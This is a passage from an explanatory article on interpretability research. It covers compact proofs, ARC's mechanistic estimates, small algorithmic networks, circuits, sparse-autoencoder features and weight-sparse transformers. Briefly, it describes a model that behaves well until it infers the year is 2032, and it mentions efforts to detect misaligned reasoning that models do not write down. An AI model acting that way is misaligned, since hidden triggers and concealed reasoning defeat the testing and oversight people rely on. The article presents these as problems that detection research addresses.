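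The remaining proofs use still more of the explanation. Attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number the head attends to. The component of the attention-score table that captures this dependence is about 620 times as large as the next one, so a proof can compute it exactly and bound the rest. The table below gives averages over the 151 models, with operations rounded to the nearest power of two. The last column gives the number of values someone would still need to measure to describe the model's behaviour if the explanation is right.

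| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Values left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Check pairs of numbers | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Also simplify attention to size alone | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |
| Also simplify the last number's direct effect | 2 million | 61.0% | 8,000 |
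| Also use a cheaper bound on what the simplifications omit | 2 million | 28.3% | 8,000 |

The first step reduces the computation by a factor of about four million and weakens the bound by less than five percentage points. The next step reduces the computation by only a factor of 16 and weakens the bound by 25 points. After that, the bounds get weaker with no real saving in computation on models of this size. Every proof from the third row of the table on still multiplies out the matrices for the copying step, because Gross and colleagues found no way to bound that step with little computation.

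The bounds also measure how faithful an explanation is. The same proof gives a higher guaranteed accuracy for models whose attention comes closer to depending on size alone.

### Proofs for other networks

The models in these experiments have no MLP, which is usually the hardest part of a network to explain. Nanda and colleagues worked out the trigonometric algorithm for modular addition but not how the MLP computes its part of it. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) describes the MLP as performing numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve by adding up thin slices, and supports this description with a formal proof.

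Other researchers have extended compact proofs to group operations, a broader class of tasks that includes modular addition and combining two rearrangements of a list. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), they found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

Researchers had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines a way to generate them automatically. A *crosscoder* resembles a sparse autoencoder, but finds a single set of features from which it can reconstruct the activations at many layers. The proof uses the reconstruction as a simplified version of the network and bounds how far the two can drift apart. If a layer can magnify differences by at most a factor K, then

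error after the layer ≤ K · (error before it) + new error.

Much of the new error comes from features that interact. Suppose one feature adds 3 to a neuron's input and another subtracts 2. The neuron outputs ReLU(1) = 1, but treating the features separately gives ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) = 3.

The researchers tried this on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The resulting bound was useful within a single MLP layer but guaranteed nothing for the whole model. They then trained crosscoders with a penalty on interactions. On average, the largest feature's share of a neuron's input rose from 30 to 60 percent, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. That makes the features easier to treat separately, but it didn't make the bound for the whole model useful.

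### How small errors add up

Depth is a problem because the bound from the formula above can grow quickly as layers are added, even though the real error may stay tiny. If K = 2 and every layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound is 0.01 after one layer, 0.03 after two and 10.23 after ten.

Gross and colleagues ran into the same problem in a network with only one layer. Its attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, each of which is close to a very simple one. Replacing all of them with their simple versions changes the scores only a little. But the proof has to allow for the small differences combining in the worst possible way, which would make the error orders of magnitude larger than it actually is, so the resulting bound was useless.

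In practice, unrelated errors mostly cancel. A hundred errors of size 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, while the worst case is 1. To use the smaller figure, a proof would have to show that these particular errors cancel, and there may be no short reason why they do. Gross and colleagues suspect that cancellation without a short reason is common in neural networks, and they suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with arguments about what typically happens.

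### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which also funded the work on compact proofs, has taken this approach. ARC once described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, but its current methods produce estimates rather than proofs.

ARC also drops the requirement that people understand the explanation. In *ARC progress update*, Eric Neyman expects neural networks to contain structures too complex for anyone to understand fully. He imagines an explanation written in a formal language, possibly as long as the network's list of weights and just as hard to read. An algorithm would use the weights and the explanation to estimate the network's average behaviour.

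ARC calls the result a *mechanistic estimate* if the algorithm deduces it from the network's weights and structure, without generalising from sample outputs. Suppose a network answers yes or no to 1,024 possible inputs, and a rough analysis of its weights suggests that half the answers are yes. We try 100 inputs and get yes every time. Sampling would now suggest that the answer is always yes. A mechanistic estimate counts the 100 known answers but keeps the original guess for the other 924:

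(100 + 462) / 1,024 = 55 percent.

To give a higher figure, the algorithm would need a structural reason to expect the answer to be yes on the remaining inputs too. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview by one of its researchers, describes the working rule as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

This rule addresses a case where sampling fails. *Low probability estimation* (Jacob Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Tests would show nothing wrong unless someone found an input that led it to infer that date. An algorithm that analysed the weights might find the branch that leads to the bad behaviour without triggering it.

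Structure can also make rare events much easier to estimate. In one of Neyman's examples, a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, so its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Observing it directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but about a million are enough to estimate the probability of each condition.

### The matching sampling principle

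ARC judges its estimates by comparing them with random sampling. If a network's score has variance σ² across inputs, the average of N random runs has an expected squared error of σ²/N. The *matching sampling principle* is a conjecture that, roughly stated, makes three claims for every network architecture:

1. There is a mechanistic algorithm that can estimate the average output of any network with this architecture, whatever its weights.
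2. For each set of weights, there is an explanation, no longer than the weights themselves, that makes the algorithm work.
3. In the time it takes to run the network N times, the algorithm achieves an expected squared error no larger than that of N random samples.

As stated, the principle has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC therefore gives the network a second input, which works like a question about its behaviour. The estimates must be good on average over random questions, and a short explanation can't list the answers to all of them.

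The main argument for the conjecture is that large surprises have causes. Suppose a rough analysis predicts that a network outputs yes half the time, but the actual rate is 49 percent. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If the difference is too large to be chance, Neyman argues, some structure must explain it, and the explanation can describe that structure. The difference could also arise by chance if only ten bits of the input matter and 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations happen to lead to yes. The explanation can then specify which bits matter, and the algorithm can check all the combinations.

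Even if a good explanation always exists, finding it may be too hard. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone did this to a network, studying the finished weights wouldn't reveal the explanation. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains that ARC wants to get around this by watching the training process and recording each structure as it forms. It also acknowledges that ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial case of finding structure and using it in an estimate.

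### A network with ten parameters

In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest has ten parameters and reads two numbers, x0 and x1, so it has to find the position of the smaller one. It is wrong on about one in 13,000 random inputs.

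After studying this network, ARC built a tidier version by hand that is always right. Its two hidden units start with

p = ReLU(x0), q = ReLU(−x0).

When the network reads the second number, they become

p′ = ReLU(x1 − p + q), q′ = ReLU(−x1 + p − q).

The first position's score is p′ − q′, and the second's is q′ − p′. Since p − q is always x0, the first score is x1 − x0, which is positive exactly when x0 is smaller. For the input 3, 5, the hidden units are first 3 and 0, then 2 and 0. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly chooses the first position.

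The trained network has the same pattern of plus and minus signs but less tidy weights. The second score minus the first is

a0 · x0 − a1 · x1,

where a0 and a1 are positive numbers that differ between six regions of the plane of possible inputs. In four regions, knowing which of the two is larger is enough to show that the network is right. In the other two, they have to be almost equal, and they are, to about one part in 2¹¹ = 2,048.

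This small mismatch causes the errors. When x0 and x1 are nearly equal, the network can choose the wrong one. The affected inputs form two thin wedges, each with an angle of about 1/4,096 radians. ARC draws the inputs from a normal distribution, so they are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The error rate is therefore the wedges' share of the full circle:

(2/4,096) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000.

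The estimate is close to the measured rate and takes only a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs.

### Counting surprise

ARC also uses the example to show what it means to understand a network fully. *Surprise accounting* measures an explanation in bits, where a result that had a chance of one in 2ⁿ counts as n bits. The total includes every surprising result that the explanation relies on, plus whatever remains surprising about the network's accuracy once the explanation is known. For the ten-parameter network, almost nothing remains surprising, so the total comes from the checks:

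| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights between hidden units is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of a0 and a1 is larger, in four regions | 4 |
| That a0 and a1 agree to one part in 2¹¹, in two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the weights. Training must have selected for nearly equal values of a0 and a1, because the network would otherwise make more mistakes. ARC therefore finds it plausible that training supplied about 40 bits, though it hasn't measured this.

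This standard rules out explanations that only list cases. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so checking each region in a deeper network would soon take more bits than the weights contain.

The next network ARC studied has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 percent of the time. The researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. Their estimate was about as efficient as sampling, and they believe they "more-or-less" understand the network fully.

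### Why 432 parameters were too many

ARC made much less progress on a network with 16 hidden units and 432 parameters that reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 percent of the time. Some of its parts are easy to read. Two of the hidden units approximately run these two lines for each new number x, starting from zero:

```python
best = best + gain        # the largest number before x
gain = max(0, x - best)   # how far x exceeds it
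```

For the sequence 3, 5, 4, `best` is 0, 3 and 5 in turn, and `gain` is 3, 2 and 0. Three other units compute similar quantities, two of which involve the largest number so far with one position left out. ARC extended this idea to build by hand a network with 22 hidden units that is right 99 percent of the time.

But ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's 16 hidden units to units in the handmade version. Most of the 11 unexplained units have many strong connections, so they can't be studied in isolation. The descriptions of the other five are approximate, and the errors grow as the units become more complicated. The same difficulty weakened the compact proofs, and here it arises in a network with only a few hundred weights.

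As a result, the partial explanation doesn't yield a good estimate of the network's accuracy. To match an estimate from 1,000 random runs, it would typically have to be within about 0.7 percentage points of the true accuracy. ARC says achieving this for most of the larger networks in the collection would be a major research breakthrough.

Readers of the forum LessWrong attempted the challenge in a discussion that begins with the comment *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*. One found a simple formula that explains over 99 percent of the variation in four units, but hadn't studied ten of the others. Another described how the network encodes positions along a spiral. A third asked for an accuracy estimate based on the weights rather than observed patterns. The replies contain further analysis but no such estimate. ARC had published no further post on AlgZoo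 by mid-November 2026.

### Progress on random networks

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) starts from the distribution of the inputs and works out, layer by layer, how the activations are distributed.

Suppose a single unit applies a ReLU to 0.6 · x1 + 0.8 · x2, where x1 and x2 are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. The sum is also normal, with mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so we can calculate the unit's average output without running any inputs. It is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. In later layers, the activations no longer follow a normal distribution exactly, so the method tracks *cumulants*, which include the means and covariances as well as numbers that describe how a distribution departs from a normal one. After each layer, it keeps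 only the most important cumulants so that the calculation stays manageable.

Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm reaches a given small error about n times faster than sampling, where n is the number of units per layer. The proof applies to sufficiently wide networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithm sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the operations that sampling did. It also estimated the probabilities of some events 100 times rarer than sampling could detect, with errors below 30 percent. However, it works less well on deeper networks, and it often takes longer to run than sampling because the researchers haven't optimised it for real hardware.

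Random networks have learned nothing, so there is no algorithm in them to explain. ARC compares this result to the first step of a proof by induction. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make some of the neglected cumulants important, and that the method would then need advice about which ones to track. ARC expects extending the method to trained networks to be much harder.

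Beating random sampling doesn't always require an explanation either. In 2026, ARC and the platform AIcrowd ran a contest to estimate the average activations of random MLPs, and entrants could use any method. One entry, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), reports a score 4.2 times better than that of ordinary sampling. It uses the same carefully chosen inputs for every network, so its advantage comes from that choice and not from understanding a particular network.

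The same is true of the available results on trained transformers. Hilton and Gabriel Wu estimated the probabilities of rare events, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, in language models with one to four layers. Their best method based on the models' internals beat ordinary sampling but did worse than *importance sampling*, which oversamples inputs likely to cause the event and then corrects for the bias.

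### Guarantees and models in use

The 95.3 percent bound that a compact proof gives for the largest-number task holds even if the researchers misinterpreted the network. A mechanistic estimate can be too high or too low for any particular network, and ARC only aims to make the error small on average. ARC also doesn't require the algorithm to check the explanation, which Neyman argues is acceptable if the process that produces explanations is accurate on average over training runs.

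The guarantees so far are weak, though. Testing a few hundred random inputs would indicate with high confidence, though not certainty, that the largest-number models are over 99 percent accurate. The 95.3 percent bound leaves nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs uncertified, and a rare but dangerous failure could be among them. A good mechanistic estimate would be more useful here because it could give the approximate probability of such a failure, even if it couldn't rule one out.

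Both approaches also need precise definitions of the inputs and of failure. These are easy to write for a network that finds the largest number, but no formula describes everything people might ask a chatbot. ARC proposes to learn the distribution of real inputs from examples while still analysing the model mechanistically. It has spent little time on this problem or on how to define good behaviour.

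The transformers that pick out the largest number have about 8,300 parameters, and the largest network that ARC more or less fully understands has 32. The best current language models are many orders of magnitude larger. The only attempt at a compact proof for a language model gave no useful bound. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director Paul Christiano notes that anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain type of maths problem, but nobody can predict the rate by analysing how the model works.

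Christiano thinks it very likely that such behaviour has an explanation in principle. He thinks it more likely than not that finding the explanation is much harder than training the network. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals, before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, at about 10 percent. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

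## What do programs explain that circuits and features do not?

The language models people use are far larger than any network that researchers have fully translated into a program. To study such models, researchers usually look for features, circuits or both. The three kinds of explanation compare as follows:

| | Features | Circuits | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of explanation | A neuron or direction, usually with a label in plain English | A component, such as an attention head, or a connection between components | A variable or a line of code |
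| Inputs covered | Any input for a single feature, but one prompt for a graph of how features interact | Usually one task and one sentence template | All inputs of a kind, often of any length |
| Test of faithfulness | How closely the features reproduce the activations, and how well the model works with the reproduction in place | How much of the model's performance remains when researchers disable everything else | How often program and network give the same output or respond alike to interventions |
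| Human effort | Checking labels and grouping related features after an automatic search | Choosing a task, then working out what each part does | Proposing an algorithm, or interpreting the operations that an automatic method leaves unnamed |
| Largest model reached | Commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama3-70B, for arithmetic | A whole four-layer transformer trained on one task, and single steps in models with 8 billion parameters |

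### Finding a circuit

To find a circuit, researchers choose a task and a number M that measures how well the model does it, such as the difference between the logits of the right and the wrong answer. They run the model on two inputs with different answers and carry the value of one connection over from one run to the other. If M changes a lot, the connection matters. Large models have too many connections to test one by one, so many automatic methods estimate the effect from a gradient, which shows how M responds to small changes:

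effect ≈ (z* − z) · ∇M.

Here z is the vector that a component normally sends along the connection, z* is the vector it sends on the other input, and ∇M is the gradient at the receiving end. If z = (1, 2), z* = (3, 1) and ∇M = (0.5, −1), the estimated effect is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−1) = 2. The researchers keep the connections with the largest effects, disable the rest, and check how well the model still does the task.

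There are many versions of each step. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library, combines thirteen search algorithms with six ways of assessing the result.

A circuit can pass the usual test even if the full model doesn't work that way. In 2020, Ramanujan and colleagues took networks with random weights and removed weights until the remainder could perform a task. Because the weights were untrained, the pruning created the ability instead of finding it. The same risk applies to programs found by pruning. One safeguard is to disable only the circuit and check whether the full model then fails.

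### Templates and input lengths

Huang and colleagues raise three objections to circuits. A circuit is tied to a template and an input length. It shows which connections matter but not what the components do with the information. And one attention head can handle several variables, which a circuit with a single node per head does not separate.

The two approaches are closely related, though, because Huang and colleagues prune their programs with a technique from circuit discovery. The resulting program is in effect a circuit with an operation specified for each part.

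Many automatic methods already find circuits that can run on inputs of any length, because they ignore positions. If a connection matters at one position, the circuit includes it at all of them. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) show that this makes circuits less accurate. A connection with an effect of +5 at one position and −5 at another gets a total of zero, so the search leaves it out. A connection with an effect of 1 at each of ten positions also outranks one with an effect of 8 at a single position. To measure how much cancellation matters, they ranked the connections in GPT-2 Small on the gift-giving sentences with and without it. The two lists of the top 1 percent differed by 17.1 percent, compared with 3.9 percent when they kept the method the same and changed only the data.

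Haklay and colleagues therefore score each connection separately at every position, including the connections through which attention moves information between positions. They first tried this on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a later year. The resulting circuits matched the model about as well as ordinary circuits that had orders of magnitude more connections.

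A *schema* handles sentences of different lengths by dividing each one into the same labelled spans. "War" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject, and the circuit treats each span as one position. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could write the schemas. When it was given the tokens that most affected the model's answer, its schemas led to circuits about as faithful as those based on human-designed schemas. The method also worked on Llama-3-8B, for the gift-giving sentences and for finding components that contribute to gender bias.

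Schemas let examples differ in wording but not in structure, because every example must have the same spans in the same order. To cover strings of all lengths in the copying task, a schema would have to treat the whole string as one span. The circuit then wouldn't specify which token matters for a given input, but the copying program does. Huang and colleagues' objection about length therefore still holds for tasks such as copying, sorting and matching brackets, where length is part of the problem, but it is weaker for sentences with a fixed structure.

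### Features and attribution graphs

Researchers can look for features without choosing a task or proposing an algorithm. A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and approximates every activation vector x as a sum of a few of them:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where most of the strengths f are zero. Suppose d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2.3, 1.5). With strengths of 1 and 2, the sum is (2.2, 1.6). The difference, (0.1, −0.1), is the reconstruction error.

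*Attribution graphs* show how features interact. Researchers at Anthropic replace a model's MLPs with *transcoders*, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict the MLPs' outputs. They then trace how much each active feature contributes to other features and to the answer on one prompt. With this method, they found the two paths by which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They did not have to propose those paths first. A researcher who started from a candidate algorithm might well have tested the column addition taught in school.

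These methods can have large reconstruction errors. In 2024, OpenAI researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features, and the model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. *Evaluating Explanations* adds that some features help to reconstruct the activations but hardly affect the model's output, and that researchers often enlarge the list of features without a clear reason.

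The graphs cover only one prompt at a time because the connections between features are too noisy to read without a specific prompt. They also don't fully explain why an attention head attends where it does, while Hayes and colleagues' programs try to predict where it will attend. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they had tried.

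Some of these problems would disappear if researchers could read a model's own neurons. They turned to autoencoders because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire blames this mostly on flawed architectures and weak tools. Researchers had found almost no readable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

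Cammarata reports that most neurons are now understandable even in models with trillions of parameters, but presents the broader theory as a working hypothesis. If the theory is right, researchers could find a program's variables without training a second network, but they would still have to work out the steps that connect those variables.

### Circuits that almost read as code

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes models that OpenAI trained to have simpler wiring. After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The sparsest models keep about one weight in 1,000, so each neuron has only a few connections.

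The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicts code equally well. When the researchers disabled only the circuit for a task, the full model did much worse on that task, so the ability was probably not just a product of the search.

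The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Each node, such as a single neuron, is much smaller than an attention head. One neuron is positive for any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines which kind of mark closes the string.

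A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. As code, this is roughly:

```python
depth = tokens.count("[") / len(tokens)
answer = "]]" if depth > threshold else "]"
```

Writing the algorithm this way makes it obvious that long lists are a weakness. For a nested list with two opening brackets among 10 tokens, it computes a depth of 0.2. If the list grows to 100 tokens with no more brackets, the depth falls to 0.02, below the 0.1 of a flat list with one opening bracket among 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The researchers could also make the sparse model fail by putting an unmatched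 opening bracket in a comment before a flat list.

Huang and colleagues' bracket program also works with averages, but it avoids this weakness by comparing them with the frequency of the start marker, which shrinks at the same rate. Readers can tell from the code which of the two models fails on long lists, but not from a feature label such as "nesting depth", which would fit both mechanisms.

The bracket circuit is more complicated than these two lines. The simplified diagram has 7 nodes and 4 connections, but the parts it describes have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The parts left out of the description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task. They are more hopeful about the quotation-mark circuit, whose main parts have only 41 connections in total.

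Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's work. Their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and use as ordinary models of the same ability. They have had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect this kind of model ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones.

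Like Transformer Programs, these circuits describe networks trained to be readable. To learn about an existing model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with *bridges*, functions that translate activations between the two. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the existing model, which became much more likely to end a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit, meant to make the existing model write a colon where a line should have ended, had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues suggest training such sparse models for narrow but important behaviours, such as deception, which would take less work than explaining everything a large model does.

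*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained one by one, which is not true of ordinary models.

### Is writing the algorithm the hard part?

Even with such small circuits, someone had to look at the parts and recognise an algorithm. Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, argued in a series of blog posts that this step is the main difficulty. Daniel Filan (2023) interviewed him about the series for a podcast.

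Casper divides explaining a network into proposing an explanation and testing it. Methods such as causal scrubbing help with testing. Proposing an explanation from the network's behaviour is a form of *program synthesis*, the automatic writing of programs that meet given requirements, while proposing one from its weights is more like translating between programming languages. Program synthesis had failed to scale to large problems. Even translation between Python and Java, which people can read, relied on many hand-written rules, so neural networks should be harder still.

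Casper concludes that success on toy tasks is weak evidence about large models, because a person can easily guess the program for a toy task. For large models, researchers would need to generate candidate programs automatically. Casper also thinks they should train networks to be easier to interpret, as Gao and colleagues later did.

Critics replied that toy problems have often led to theories that helped solve real ones. Casper accepted this but said work on toy problems should eventually produce competitive tools, and he saw no clear trend in that direction after six years of research on circuits. Another objection is that almost any scientific model, such as the equations for the movement of stars, could count as a program in this sense. That makes the comparison less informative, but it doesn't make the search for candidates easier.

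Later work partly supports Casper. D-RASP decompilation is a kind of translation, and it has succeeded only on small models that do one task. But Casper's argument relies on how badly computers wrote programs at the time. Generating candidate programs has since become much easier, as Hayes and colleagues' attention programs show, so testing them may now be a larger share of the work than Casper expected.

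### Choosing an explanation for a purpose

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* compares methods by qualities that philosophers of science look for in a good theory. The framework gives the most weight to three of them. An explanation should be *simple*, which they prefer to measure by the length of its description. It should be *fruitful*, meaning that it correctly predicts things its authors had not yet observed. And it should be *hard to vary*, which means that no small edit to the explanation E would increase

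log P(data | E) − complexity(E).

Suppose a researcher adds a 20-bit exception to a program. If the exception improves the fit to the data by only 5 bits, the program was better without it. If it improves the fit by 50 bits, the original program was not hard to vary.

By these standards, Ayonrinde and Jaburi find explanations based on sparse autoencoders testable but too easy to adjust, because features that don't affect the output can take almost any value. Circuits do better at identifying causes. But researchers usually study each circuit separately, even when two tasks share components, and have few general laws about which circuits a network will learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are most positive about compact proofs, which reward both accuracy and brevity. A compact proof evaluates an explanation found by another method, so it can't replace features, circuits or programs.

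They don't rate program explanations as a separate category, but the same standards apply. A short extracted program is simple and makes definite predictions about new inputs. It is also fairly hard to vary if pruning has removed every line that made no difference. The conjecture about short RASP-L programs and length generalization could become one of the general laws that circuit research lacks. These advantages are unavailable when a network has no short program or researchers can't find one.

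Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best choice among programs, circuits and features depends on the purpose. A faithful program is the most useful for predicting a model's behaviour on untested inputs or proving something about that behaviour. Circuits are better for finding which parts of a model to change, or which parts several tasks share. Features are the most practical starting point when a large model behaves strangely and nobody knows what to look for.

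Leading AI companies now concentrate on problems of this last kind. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to break models down into understandable components and describe how they interact. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to detect misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people learn less from reading its text. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

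Anthropic still supports work on sparse autoencoders but has also developed tools that read activations more directly. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved *Jacobian lens*, which uses one linear map per layer to show which concepts a model represents there. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate results of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions. These intermediate results could serve as a program's variables, but the lens doesn't show how the model computes one from another.
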